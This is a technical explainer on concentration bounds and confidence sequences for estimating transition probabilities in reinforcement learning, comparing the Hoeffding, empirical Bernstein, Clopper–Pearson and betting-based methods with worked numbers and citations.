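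At p̂ = 0.5, the empirical Bernstein bound is never tighter than Hoeffding's. The variance is then at its maximum, so estimating it doesn't help, and the bound contains ln(4/δ) instead of Hoeffding's ln(2/δ). The larger logarithm alone makes the radius 9% wider, however much data the agent collects. For the same reason, the threshold in the last column never rises above 0.30.

*What Are the Odds?* reports that bounds with an estimated variance beat Hoeffding's only when p is away from 1/2 and n is large. The required n depends on p̂. It is about 3,500 when p̂ is 20% and fewer than 100 when p̂ is 1%.

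The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval throughout. After one hazard in 100 tries, its upper limit is 0.054, compared with 0.143 for empirical Bernstein. More data narrows the relative gap but doesn't close it, because for large n both radii are multiples of the standard deviation of p̂. At δ = 0.05 the multiple is 1.96 for Clopper–Pearson and √(2 ln 80) = 2.96 for empirical Bernstein.

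Clopper–Pearson also improves on Hoeffding at p = 1/2, where the variance is largest. Budde and colleagues calculate how many samples guarantee a radius of 0.01 at 95% confidence for any p. The Hoeffding bound requires 18,445 samples and Clopper–Pearson requires 9,701. Hoeffding's inequality uses the correct variance at p = 1/2, so the entire difference comes from the exponential method, which overstates tail probabilities.

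The overstatement matters less when δ is small. At δ = 0.05 the Hoeffding bound needs about 1.9 times as many samples for a fair coin, but at δ = one in a million it needs only about 1.2 times as many. Models with many transitions have a small δ for each interval, because the total failure probability is divided among the intervals. *What Are the Odds?* measured the effect on benchmark models with a total δ of 0.1. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44 (1.28 on average), and the larger models tended to gain less.

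### An outcome that never occurred

Suppose now that the agent tries an action n times and never lands in the hazard. Only an upper limit is of interest, so we can assign it the whole failure probability. If the hazard's chance is p, all n tries avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the exact limit,

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tries without a hazard, the limit is 0.003.

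The relative-entropy bound gives exactly the same answer, because kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p). It adds no slack here because λ can grow without limit. As λ grows, e^(−λ·count) tends to 1 if the count is zero and to 0 otherwise, so its mean tends to the probability of a zero count.

The empirical Bernstein bound does much worse. The sample variance is zero, so the square-root term disappears and leaves

7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) ≈ 8.6/n.

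Solving Bernstein's inequality for p helps surprisingly little, with a limit of about 7.9/n. Seldin's refined relaxation gives 6/n.

An agent that never encounters the hazard needs 149 tries with the exact limit to show that the hazard's probability is below 2%. It needs 432 with empirical Bernstein and 3,745 with Hoeffding. If the agent keeps the two-sided convention, which gives the upper limit only half of δ, the exact limit rises to 3.7/n and the empirical Bernstein limit to 10.2/n.

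Implementations of Clopper–Pearson must handle k = 0 separately, because the Beta formula for the lower limit is undefined there. *What Are the Odds?* sets the lower limit to zero and keeps the upper limit. Kueffner and colleagues replace the interval with [0, 1], which is valid but discards the upper limit. The upper limit of 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so n tries without observing a transition can't show that it is impossible.

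### Why proofs still use the empirical Bernstein bound

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for estimating probabilities and say that the Hoeffding bound should not be used for this. For a single transition probability, the same comparison also favors Clopper–Pearson over empirical Bernstein. Theorists still use empirical Bernstein for reasons that have little to do with the width of one interval.

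One reason is its simple formula. A proof about a learning algorithm has to add up confidence radii over many visits, which is easy when each radius is a multiple of 1/√n plus a multiple of 1/n, and hard when it is a quantile of a Beta distribution. But simplicity alone is a weak reason, because Seldin's refined relaxation has an equally simple formula and is tighter for rare outcomes.

The generality of Maurer and Pontil's theorem matters more. A planner usually needs the average value of the next state, where a state's value is the reward the agent can still expect from there. These values can lie anywhere in a range. The theorem covers both these values and rewards once they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

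For example, suppose the next state was worth 1 in half of 1,000 tries and 0.9 in the other half. The average is 0.95 and the variance is 0.0025. The relative-entropy bound remains valid here, but it treats the data like 0/1 data with the same mean, whose variance would be 0.0475, or 19 times larger. The relative-entropy bound gives a lower limit of 0.929 for the average value, and empirical Bernstein gives 0.935. With more data, the empirical Bernstein radius becomes about a quarter of the relative-entropy radius.

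For bounded rewards, Budde and colleagues instead recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a confidence band around the whole distribution. The lower limit is in effect the mean after moving a fixed share of the observations, starting with the largest, down to the lowest possible value. In the example this share is 4.3%, and the lower limit is 0.907. They prove that the resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is at least half as wide. It therefore shrinks like 1/√n even when the data hardly vary, whereas the empirical Bernstein radius then shrinks almost like 1/n.

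The split-kl inequality, a newer method that Seldin also presents, can give a tighter bound than all of these. It breaks a variable with several possible values into 0/1 pieces and applies the relative-entropy bound to each. The value in the example is 0.9 plus 0.1 times a 0/1 variable, so the split-kl radius is a tenth of 0.043, or 0.0043, compared with 0.015 for empirical Bernstein. But the user must know the possible values or choose a grid in advance, and using K pieces increases the log factor from ln(1/δ) to ln(K/δ). A learning agent doesn't know the values of the next states beforehand, because they depend on the transition probabilities it is trying to estimate.

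The radius of the empirical Bernstein bound also includes the variance explicitly. Over a whole episode, the variances of the next-state values can't all be large, because the variance of the total reward limits their expected sum. A proof can use this limit only if the variance appears in the radius.

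## One guarantee for all states, actions and visit counts

Separate 95% intervals become unreliable when a planner favors the actions whose estimates look best. Suppose each of the 1,000 state–action pairs in the example has a true hazard chance of 1%. The agent tries each pair 1,000 times and then picks the one with the fewest observed hazards. The expected count is 10 for each pair, but on average about ten pairs will show three hazards or fewer, so the agent almost certainly picks one of those. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three hazards in 1,000 tries ends just under 0.009, below the true value of 0.01. The interval for the chosen pair is therefore wrong in practically every run, even though the interval for any pair fixed in advance is wrong less than 5% of the time.

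This problem disappears if all the intervals are correct at once, because the chosen pair's interval is then correct no matter how the agent chose the pair.

### Dividing δ among the entries

A model with S states and A actions has S²A transition probabilities, or entries, which is 100,000 in the example. If each entry's interval fails with probability δ/(S²A), then by the union bound all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, each interval's failure probability is 0.05/100,000, or 5 in 10 million.

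The log factor L in the two-sided empirical Bernstein radius rises from ln(4/δ) = 4.4 to ln(4S²A/δ) = 15.9. The hazard's empirical Bernstein radius grows from 0.020 to 0.055, and the Hoeffding radius grows from 0.043 to 0.087.

The union bound holds even though the entries are far from independent. If all 100,000 failures were independent, each interval's share of the failure probability could rise only from 5.00 to 5.13 in 10 million, which would lower L by 0.03. The bound is overly conservative only when failures tend to happen together.

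### Random visit counts

So far the designer has fixed the number of tries n in advance. A learning agent decides as it goes along, and its decisions depend on what it has seen. Consider an agent that tries an action until it first lands in the hazard and then never tries it again. If this happens on try N, the estimate is 1/N. Its average value is

E[1/N] = p ln(1/p)/(1 − p),

which is 0.047 at p = 0.01, almost five times the true chance.

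The proofs of the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities assume n independent draws, so they don't apply to this agent's data. Once we know that the agent stopped after N tries, we know that the first N − 1 were safe and the last was a hazard. More realistic agents have the same problem in a milder form, because they return to actions that went well and avoid those that went badly.

### The stack argument

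The standard solution is to imagine, for each state–action pair (s, a), an infinite list, or stack, of next states drawn independently from p(·|s, a) before the agent starts. On the agent's n-th visit to the pair, the environment moves it to the n-th state on the list.

In the original process, the next state has distribution p(·|s, a) at every visit to (s, a), whatever happened before. The same is true in the imagined process, because the next unrevealed item has that distribution and is independent of everything the agent has seen. Every possible history therefore has the same probability in both processes, so a guarantee proved for one holds for the other.

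For any fixed n, the first n items in the stack are independent draws, even if the agent never makes n visits, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them directly. If the agent does make n visits, its estimate is exactly the average over those n items. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) states the key point that position n in the stack does not depend on the data, although the episode in which the n-th visit occurs may.

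If the intervals for all n are correct, the agent's current interval is correct at every step of every episode, because its current count is one of those n. This holds under any rule for choosing actions. The agent that quits after its first hazard still has a biased estimate, but its interval is correct. For instance, if its first try ends in the hazard, the estimate is 1, but the interval for n = 1 runs from 0 to 1.

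The argument requires the transition probabilities to stay the same over time. If a machine wears out and a hazard becomes more likely, the outcomes observed at a state-action pair are no longer identically distributed.

### A share for every count

The agent may run indefinitely, so there are infinitely many counts to cover, and they can't all have the same share of δ. The shares have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A common choice relies on the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The weights 6/(π²n²) then add up to 1, and the interval for one entry at count n gets a failure probability of

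6δ/(π²n²S²A).

For the hazard after 1,000 tries, this is about 3 in 10 trillion. Covering all visit counts adds ln(π²n²/6), which is 14.3 here, to the log factor. The table shows the effect on the hazard's radius, with 10 hazards in 1,000 tries and δ = 0.05 throughout.

| What the guarantee covers | L | Variance term | 1/n term | Emp. Bernstein radius | Hoeffding radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
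| One entry, n fixed | 4.4 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 2.2 |
| All 100,000 entries, n fixed | 15.9 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 1.6 |
| All entries, every n | 30.2 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.121 | 1.3 |

Going from one statement to infinitely many multiplies L by only about seven, but this removes most of the advantage that the empirical Bernstein radius gains over the Hoeffding radius by using the variance. Its variance term is proportional to √L and grows by a factor of 2.6, while its 1/n term is proportional to L and grows by a factor of 6.9, to three quarters of the radius. The Hoeffding radius is proportional to √L and grows by a factor of only 2.8.

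More data restores empirical Bernstein's advantage. After 100,000 tries with 1% hazards, its radius in the last row would be 3.7 times narrower than Hoeffding's. To show that the hazard's chance is below 2%, an agent using empirical Bernstein needs 2,500 tries if the guarantee covers one entry, 9,000 if it covers all entries, and 20,600 if it covers all entries and counts. With Hoeffding, the agent needs 18,400, 76,000 and about 200,000 tries, respectively.

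The last step makes the intervals wider than necessary. The intervals at 1,000 and 1,001 visits use almost the same data, so they usually fail together, and a union bound is loosest when failures overlap. The weights also assign 99% of δ to counts below 59, where the radius exceeds 1 and the interval can't fail. There are better ways to cover all visit counts, but proofs often use the simple weights because they are easy to check.

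### The confidence theorem for UCRL2B

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2019) give a complete proof of this kind in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, is a learning algorithm that keeps a set of plausible models and follows the policy that would do best in the most favorable of them. UCRL2B replaces UCRL2's Hoeffding-type intervals with empirical Bernstein intervals, which improves the regret bound.

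The agent in this setting is never reset to a starting state. Its "episodes" are the periods between policy updates, and each ends when the agent has visited some state-action pair as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Episode lengths depend on the data and the number of episodes is not known in advance, so a fixed schedule of intervals would not work. The proof instead uses the stack argument, which Fruit and colleagues credit to Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on bandit algorithms.

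Theorem 10 states that the true model ever falls outside the set of plausible models with probability at most δ/3. The agent has to learn the rewards as well as the transitions, so the proof divides the failure probability between them. At count n, each transition entry gets δ/(10n²S²A), and each pair's average reward gets δ/(10n²SA). There are S²A transition entries and SA rewards, so at each count

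- the transitions add up to δ/(10n²);
- the rewards also add up to δ/(10n²).

Together this is δ/(5n²). Summing over all n multiplies δ/5 by π²/6, which gives

π²δ/30 ≈ 0.329δ ≤ δ/3.

A pair with no visits needs no share, because its radius is larger than 1.

The proof uses the 2007 inequality of Audibert and colleagues, which fails with probability at most 3e⁻ˣ. Setting this equal to δ/(10n²S²A) gives x = ln(30n²S²A/δ), and the radius is

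√( 2p̂(1 − p̂)x/n ) + 3x/n.

For the hazard, x is 31.7 and the radius is 0.120.

### Why published radii have doubled coefficients

The algorithm itself uses a different formula:

2√( p̂(1 − p̂)ℓ/n ) + 6ℓ/n, with ℓ = ln(6SAn/δ).

This logarithm contains S instead of S², and n instead of n², so it may look as if the radius didn't cover all the entries and counts. The coefficients make up for that. Moving the 2 under the square root turns it into a 4, so compared with the earlier formula, the 2 under the root has become 4 and the 3 in the last term has become 6. Doubling a coefficient has the same effect as doubling the logarithm, and doubling a logarithm squares its argument:

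2 ln(6SAn/δ) = ln(36S²A²n²/δ²).

The new argument is larger than the required 30n²S²A/δ, so the published radius is valid but wider. For the hazard, it is 0.139 instead of 0.120. A Hoeffding radius with the same failure probability would be 0.125, so at 1,000 visits the more convenient formula gives a wider radius than the bound it was meant to improve on.

The same device explains the 4 and the 14/3 in Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, an algorithm for learning under a safety limit. Its radius is

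√( 4p̂(1 − p̂)L/n ) + 14L/(3n), with L = ln(2SAHK/δ),

where K is the number of episodes and H the number of steps in each. Maurer and Pontil's bound has 2 and 7/3 in these places. Bura and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, so they have HS²A entries. At each step the agent can visit a given pair at most once per episode, so K counts are enough. If each direction of error may fail with probability δ in total, Maurer and Pontil's bound requires the logarithm ln(2S²AHK/δ). Doubling L supplies the missing S and a lot more, since the squared argument is too large by a factor of 2AHK/δ.

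That factor matters in practice. Suppose the example has 20 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, and the agent has visited the pair 1,000 times at the step in question. The published radius for the hazard is then 0.136, while the undoubled radius with the required logarithm is 0.087. Regret bounds usually ignore constant factors, so the larger radius makes no difference to theorists, but someone who implements the algorithm would do better to use the undoubled bound.

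Similar coefficients can also come from replacing n − 1 with n, using n ≤ 2(n − 1). *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) does this in its radius 2√(p̂β/n) + 5β/n, where β = ln(16S²AK/δ) already contains every factor that the union bound requires. The larger coefficients are needed for two visits, but for 1,000 visits they more than double the last term unnecessarily.

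This formula also has p̂ where the variance p̂(1 − p̂) would normally be. So does the widely copied radius of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*:

2√( p̂ℓ/(n − 1) ) + 14ℓ/(3(n − 1)), with ℓ = ln(TSA/δ) for T episodes.

The substitution is harmless for a rare hazard, because 1 − p̂ is close to 1. But for a transition that happens 99% of the time, it makes the variance term ten times larger than necessary.

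### Known and unlimited runs

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) uses Jin and colleagues' radius for an agent that learns from comparisons between options. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) relies on the same guarantee for all T episodes. *Bi-Level Online Provisioning and Scheduling with Switching Costs and Cross-Level Constraints* (2026) has the same log factor as Bura and colleagues. All of these assume that the designer knows the number of episodes beforehand. The table compares their budgets with those for runs of unlimited length.

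| Source | Length of run | Logarithm in the radius | Transition guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bura and colleagues | K episodes of H steps | ln(2SAHK/δ) | 1 − 2δ |
| Jin and colleagues | T episodes | ln(TSA/δ) | 1 − 4δ |
| *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* | K episodes | ln(16S²AK/δ) | 1 − δ/4 |
| Fruit and colleagues | unlimited | ln(6SAn/δ) | 1 − δ/3, rewards included |

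The meaning of δ varies between rows. Bura and colleagues also need guarantees for the rewards, the safety costs and the visit counts, and they call the event that all the guarantees hold the "good event". Its probability is at least 1 − 5δ, so δ = 0.05 guarantees only 75%, and a 95% guarantee requires δ = 0.01. Using the smaller δ has little effect on the bounds because it adds just 1.6 to the logarithm.

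For unlimited runs, weights other than 6/(π²n²) also work. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) uses 1/(n(n + 1)) to bound the total probability of next states that the agent hasn't seen yet. Each weight equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so neighboring terms cancel and the sum is exactly 1. At large n these weights are about 1.6 times the usual ones, which lowers the logarithm by about 0.5.

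Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study a seller who learns how a market responds over an unlimited series of auctions. They use Jin and colleagues' coefficients with the logarithm ln(ASk/ζ), where k is the current episode number and ζ plays the role of δ. The failure probabilities over all episodes sum to at most 2π²ζ/3. Summing over episodes instead of visit counts takes extra care, because the episode number doesn't determine how often the agent has visited a pair, and a bound for a fixed sample size doesn't apply directly to a random one.

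Leon and Etesami also intersect each new set of plausible models with all the earlier ones, so the set never grows. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* does the same with its intervals. Intersecting adds no failure probability, because if all the sets contain the true model, so does their intersection.

Knowing the length of the run helps only modestly. If no pair can have more than N visits, each count can get an equal share, 1/N. This is larger than 6/(π²n²), the share used without a limit, only if N is less than about 1.6n². After 1,000 visits, a known limit of 10,000 reduces the hazard's radius from 0.095 to 0.081, but equal shares would increase the radius if the limit were above 1.6 million. If the agent keeps learning after it reaches the limit, the guarantee doesn't cover the new estimates.

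## Repeated checking and the choice of confidence level

Suppose an agent that has to meet the 2% safety rule updates its upper limit on an action's hazard probability after every episode and stops testing as soon as the limit is low enough. If the formula for the limit assumes one planned sample size, the guarantee no longer holds. Each check is another chance for the limit to fall below the true probability, and the agent may stop testing because of such an error.

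Suppose the true chance of a hazard is 2% per try, so any upper limit below 2% is false. The agent recomputes the Clopper–Pearson limit after every try and allows a 2.5% chance of this error each time. If it meets no hazard, the limit first drops below 2% after 183 tries, and the chance of 183 safe tries in a row is the intended 2.5%. If it has met one hazard, the limit drops below 2% after about 280 tries, and if it has met two, after about 360. By try 510, the chance that the agent has accepted a false limit at least once is about 6%, and it keeps rising with further tries.

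Giving every visit count its own share of δ, as in the previous section, prevents this error but makes the intervals very wide. Other fixes widen them much less.

### Why a fixed-size interval eventually fails

The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running average strays in the long run. For independent observations with standard deviation σ, the distance between the average and the mean keeps returning to about

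σ√(2 ln ln n / n),

infinitely often and with probability 1. An interval for a planned sample size has a radius of some fixed multiple of σ/√n when n is large. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the average eventually strays further than the radius, and the interval misses the mean.

Kueffner and colleagues generalize this in their Lemma 1, which covers any interval that contains the sample average and whose largest possible width shrinks like √(ln(1/δ)/n). The Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals all qualify. For a fair coin and any small enough δ, the probability that every interval in an infinite sequence contains the true mean is zero.

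The eventual failure can take a very long time to occur. At δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson radius is 1.96 standard deviations of the average, and √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96 at about 920 tosses. The Hoeffding radius for a fair coin is 2.72 standard deviations, which √(2 ln ln n) passes at about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses. The first failure can come much earlier than these figures, but they help explain why Kueffner and colleagues found no existing program with Hoeffding intervals that failed reliably.

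They also give an example in which reuse fails with certainty. An agent starts in one state, where its only action leads to a second state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. The only action in the second state always reaches the goal, so the agent reaches the goal with probability p. An algorithm estimates this probability by multiplying the intervals for the two transitions, and it stops once the product is narrower than a tolerance ε.

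Suppose the algorithm repeatedly samples the first action and neglects the second, whose interval stays at [0, 1]. The interval for the product is then [0, U], where U is the upper limit for p. If ε equals p, the algorithm stops only when U falls below p, so the interval for p is wrong whenever the algorithm stops. The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that this eventually happens.

The example is contrived, since the tolerance has to equal the unknown probability. An algorithm given the support could also rule out failure under the second action, although a tiny chance of failure there would prevent this. The example still refutes any proof that relies only on each interval being valid at its own sample size. Kueffner and colleagues find this flaw in six published methods of statistical model checking, a field that uses simulated runs to estimate how likely a system is to reach a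 goal or a failure. Two of these researchers had worked on methods in that list. The flawed proofs assume that an algorithm's error probability, given that it has stopped, is the same as that of a single interval. A seventh method, from 2019, is designed to divide δ among its rounds of inference, but a bug in its original code prevented this.

The risk from repeated checking depends on the interval. An agent can stop when a single Hoeffding interval reaches a target width without doing harm, because the width depends only on n and so the stopping point is known in advance. An empirical Bernstein or Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the sample contains fewer hazards, so an agent that waits for one of these to reach a target width will stop earliest on samples that underestimate the hazard.

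An agent that may stop at any time needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ. A weaker guarantee is not enough, because the agent's rule might be to stop at the first wrong interval.

### Spending δ over a grid

One solution is to check only at sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃, … chosen in advance and to divide δ among these checks. Between checks, the agent keeps its latest interval.

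Kueffner and colleagues compare shares that shrink like 1/i² with shares that halve at every check. The table shows how fast the log factor L grows under each schedule, apart from ln(1/δ) and constants. The radius is roughly proportional to √(L/n).

| Checks take place | Shares proportional to 1/i² | Shares proportional to 1/2ⁱ |
|---|---|---|
| every b tries | 2 ln(n/b) | (n/b) ln 2 |
| after b·iᶜ tries | (2/c) ln(n/b) | (n/b)^(1/c) ln 2 |
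| after b·2ⁱ tries | 2 ln log₂(n/b) | ln(n/b) |

If the share halves at each check and the checks are evenly spaced, L grows in proportion to n, so the radius never shrinks to zero. For example, if an agent checks every 100 tries, its Hoeffding radius never falls below about 0.059, no matter how much data it collects. With shares proportional to 1/i², the radius shrinks to zero on all these grids. These shares work best when the checks are far apart.

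The hazard in the earlier example occurred 10 times in 1,000 tries. With δ = 0.05 for this transition alone, the empirical Bernstein radius is 0.020 for a planned sample of 1,000, and 0.063 if every count gets a share of δ. If the agent checks only after 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and so on, the check at 1,000 is the fourth and the radius is 0.030, but the agent then learns nothing new until its next check at 2,000 tries.

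### Stitching

Stitching, also called peeling, fills these gaps. It divides the visit counts into blocks, each ending at η times its starting count for a fixed η, and gives each block a share of δ. A single inequality then covers every count within a block. Since there are about ln n/ln η blocks up to count n, the log factor grows like ln ln n, the slowest growth possible under the law of the iterated logarithm.

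Bernstein's proof uses a parameter λ whose best value depends on n. The bound uses the same λ for every count in a block, so λ is slightly off for most of them and the bound is looser. Shorter blocks reduce this loss but split the allowed failure probability into more shares.

Bourel and colleagues use η = 1.12 in their Bernstein intervals, which they solve for p. Their log factor for each direction of error is

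1.12 · ln( ln(n + 1) · ln(1.12n) / (δ′ ln² 1.12) ),

where δ′ is that direction's failure probability. For the hazard it is 13.4, compared with 18.0 if every count gets its own share. The upper limit falls from 0.062 to 0.050. For a planned sample size it would be 0.025.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

The single inequality for a whole block comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. It is easiest to explain through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each try, at odds that would be fair if the hazard chance were q. Before each try, the gambler predicts a hazard chance u from the earlier tries. Each try multiplies the gambler's wealth M by u/q if a hazard occurs and by (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

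If q is the true chance, the average multiplier is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to gain, however clever the predictions. A process whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To see why, let the gambler quit on reaching 1/δ. The average final wealth is still at most 1, which would be impossible if more than a share δ of gamblers quit with 1/δ each.

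The confidence set after n tries consists of every q for which M is still below 1/δ. The probability that at least one of these sets excludes the true p is at most δ, so the sets form a confidence sequence.

Kueffner and colleagues' Beta test is of this type. Its prediction after k hazards in n tries is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The plain share k/n would not work because it is zero until the first hazard, and that hazard would then reduce the gambler's wealth to zero permanently. After 10 hazards in 1,000 tries, the Beta test gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.028. Its upper limit is below the 0.030 that the empirical Bernstein bound gives for a single planned sample size, even though the Beta test holds at every sample size.

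### An empirical Bernstein confidence sequence

The Beta test works only for 0/1 data. For other bounded quantities, such as the value of the next state, an inequality by Steven Howard and colleagues provides a supermartingale. Let X be an observation between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and let X̂ be any prediction of it from earlier data. For every λ from 0 up to (but not including) 1,

E[ exp( λ(X − μ) − ψ(λ)(X − X̂)² ) ] ≤ 1, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

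The squared prediction error stands inside the exponential, so the variance needs no separate guarantee, unlike in Maurer and Pontil's proof. The remaining difficulty is the choice of λ. Howard and colleagues stitch, with a different λ for each block. With the parameters that Chugg and Ramdas recommend, the two-sided radius is approximately

( √(2.06·V·H + 1.46·H²) + 1.21·H ) / n, with H = 1.4 ln ln(2V) + ln(10.4/δ).

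Here V is the sum of the squared prediction errors, or 1 if the sum is smaller.

In their paper of December 2025, Chugg and Ramdas instead swap the roles of λ and the prediction error. They show that

E[ exp( ξ(X − μ) − ξ²ψ(|X − X̂|) ) ] ≤ 1

for every ξ between −1 and 1. The exponent is now quadratic in ξ, so it's possible to average over many values of ξ instead of choosing one. The average of several supermartingales is again a supermartingale. With weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, cut off at −1 and 1, this leads to the radius

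(2/n) · √( U·(ℓ + ½ ln(2U)) ),

where

U = 1/(2κ²) + Σ ψ(|Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ|),

ℓ = ln( κZ / (δ(1 − e^(−U/4))) ),

and Z is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −1/κ and 1/κ. Chugg and Ramdas suggest κ = 0.25 and the prediction X̂ᵢ = (½ + X₁ + … + Xᵢ₋₁)/i. The formula holds at all sample sizes from the first at which

√(π/U) · (e^(U/4) − ½) ≥ κZ√(2π)/δ.

At δ = 0.05 this requires U to be about 13. If a hazard occurs on every hundredth try, the second hazard is enough to meet this requirement. After 1,000 tries U is about 46, and the radius is 0.027.

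The table compares upper limits for the hazard, for one transition at δ = 0.05.

| Method | Sample sizes covered | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | one | 0.030 |
| Empirical Bernstein, a share for each count | all | 0.073 |
| Empirical Bernstein, checks at 125, 250, 500, … | the grid | 0.040 |
| Stitched Bernstein, solved for p (Bourel and colleagues) | all | 0.050 |
| Closed form of Chugg and Ramdas | all from the second hazard | 0.037 |
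| Stitched empirical Bernstein (Howard and colleagues) | all | 0.033 |
| Beta test | all | 0.028 |

Covering all sample sizes need not widen the bound much. The stitched empirical Bernstein radius is 0.023, about a sixth larger than the fixed-size radius of 0.020.

In Chugg and Ramdas's simulations, their closed form was narrower than the stitched one until n exceeded about a million. For the rare hazard, the stitched one is already narrower at n = 1,000, because the closed form's width depends on the mean of 2ψ(|X − μ|) instead of the variance. The two are nearly equal for small errors, but ψ(x) grows without limit as x approaches 1, and an agent that predicts a 1% chance is off by 0.99 when the hazard occurs. At p = 0.01 the mean is 0.072, about seven times the variance. Chugg and Ramdas acknowledge this problem for very skewed distributions.

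If the mean changes over time, both sequences remain valid for the average of the means so far. They could therefore track the average hazard chance of a machine that wears out, though that average would lag behind the current chance. Chugg and Ramdas also derive a stitched version of their sequence that shrinks at the optimal rate, √(ln ln n/n), but they consider such rates mostly of theoretical interest.

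### How the methods perform

Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on 15 benchmark models, which ranged from 62 to about 345,000 states. Each method estimated the best achievable probability of reaching a goal, and they counted the sampled runs it needed to reach a set precision. They ran each method ten times on each model and compared it with the best method for that model. A score of 2 means that a method needed, on geometric average, twice as many sampled runs as the best.

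| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Beta test | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, doubling gaps between checks | 1.6 |
| Betting Bernstein | 1.8 |
| Stitched Bernstein | 2.0 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding, doubling gaps between checks | 2.7 |
| Hoeffding, a share for each count | 3.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein, doubling gaps between checks | 4.1 |
| Empirical Bernstein, a share for each count | 5.0 |
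| Hoeffding, separate rounds | 22 |
| The 2019 method | 50 |

The betting version recomputes λ from the earlier data before each observation. The value test, which the authors invented, directly bounds the average value of the next state instead of estimating individual transition probabilities. The value test ran out of time on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1.

Empirical Bernstein did well as a confidence sequence, but with a union bound over sample sizes it did worse than Hoeffding. On a model of a randomized agreement protocol, the union-bound version needed about 100,000 samples, compared with 58,000 for Hoeffding and 39,000 for the stitched Bernstein confidence sequence. This fits the earlier calculations for the hazard, where the larger log factor inflated the 1/n term. Many transitions in such models are also far from rare, so estimating the variance helps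 less.

Better intervals account for only part of the improvement over older methods. The older procedure divides δ among rounds first, and in each round it collects samples, computes intervals for all transitions and solves the model. The new procedure divides δ among the state–action pairs first and updates its estimates after every sample, so it can direct further sampling to where it is most useful. When both procedures used Hoeffding's inequality and halving shares, switching to the new one lowered the score from 22 to 2.7. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the value test then only halved the score.

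The scores are rough because Kueffner and colleagues counted any run over 120 seconds as twice the worst result and used precision targets from 0.05 to 0.9. A target of 0.9 barely constrains an estimate of a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

### One δ for the run or one for each episode

So far, δ has limited the probability of any failure during the whole run. Some algorithms instead allow a failure probability of δ in each episode, which is a much weaker guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the set of plausible models could exclude the true model in as many as 500 episodes on average, and almost every run might contain at least one such episode.

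A schedule that assigns a level to each episode can give a guarantee for the whole run. If episode k gets δ/(2k²), the same series as for visit counts, the levels sum to at most π²δ/12 ≈ 0.82δ, however long the run. At episode 10,000 this schedule adds ln(2k²) = 19.1 to the log factor, whereas an equal split among 10,000 episodes would add 9.2. Each episode's guarantee must also cover every visit count that the agent might have reached by then. An agent with a confidence sequence needs neither adjustment, because a single δ already covers every episode.

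A shrinking schedule still has one advantage over a single δ, under which an unlucky run may go wrong forever. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, describe an algorithm that follows an inferior policy forever with probability δ and the best policy otherwise. It has no regret with probability 1 − δ, but its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. With a schedule whose failure probabilities have a finite sum over the episodes, with probability 1 only finitely many episodes have a confidence set that excludes the true model. An agent that intersects each new set with all the earlier ones loses this benefit, because one set that excludes the true model excludes it from every later intersection.

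### Choosing the level after seeing the data

An agent might also choose δ after looking at the data. The intervals discussed here are nested, so for the same data, a stricter level gives a wider interval that contains the narrower one. If the 95% interval contains p, so do the 99% and 99.9% intervals. With probability at least 95%, the intervals at all stricter levels therefore all contain p, and no union bound over these levels is needed.

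But this doesn't allow the agent to quote the stricter level. Suppose it tries an action 1,000 times and reports the strictest confidence level at which the upper limit still satisfies the 2% rule. After 10 hazards, that level is about 99% for the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. If the true hazard chance is slightly above 2%, every report that the action passes is false, whatever level it quotes.

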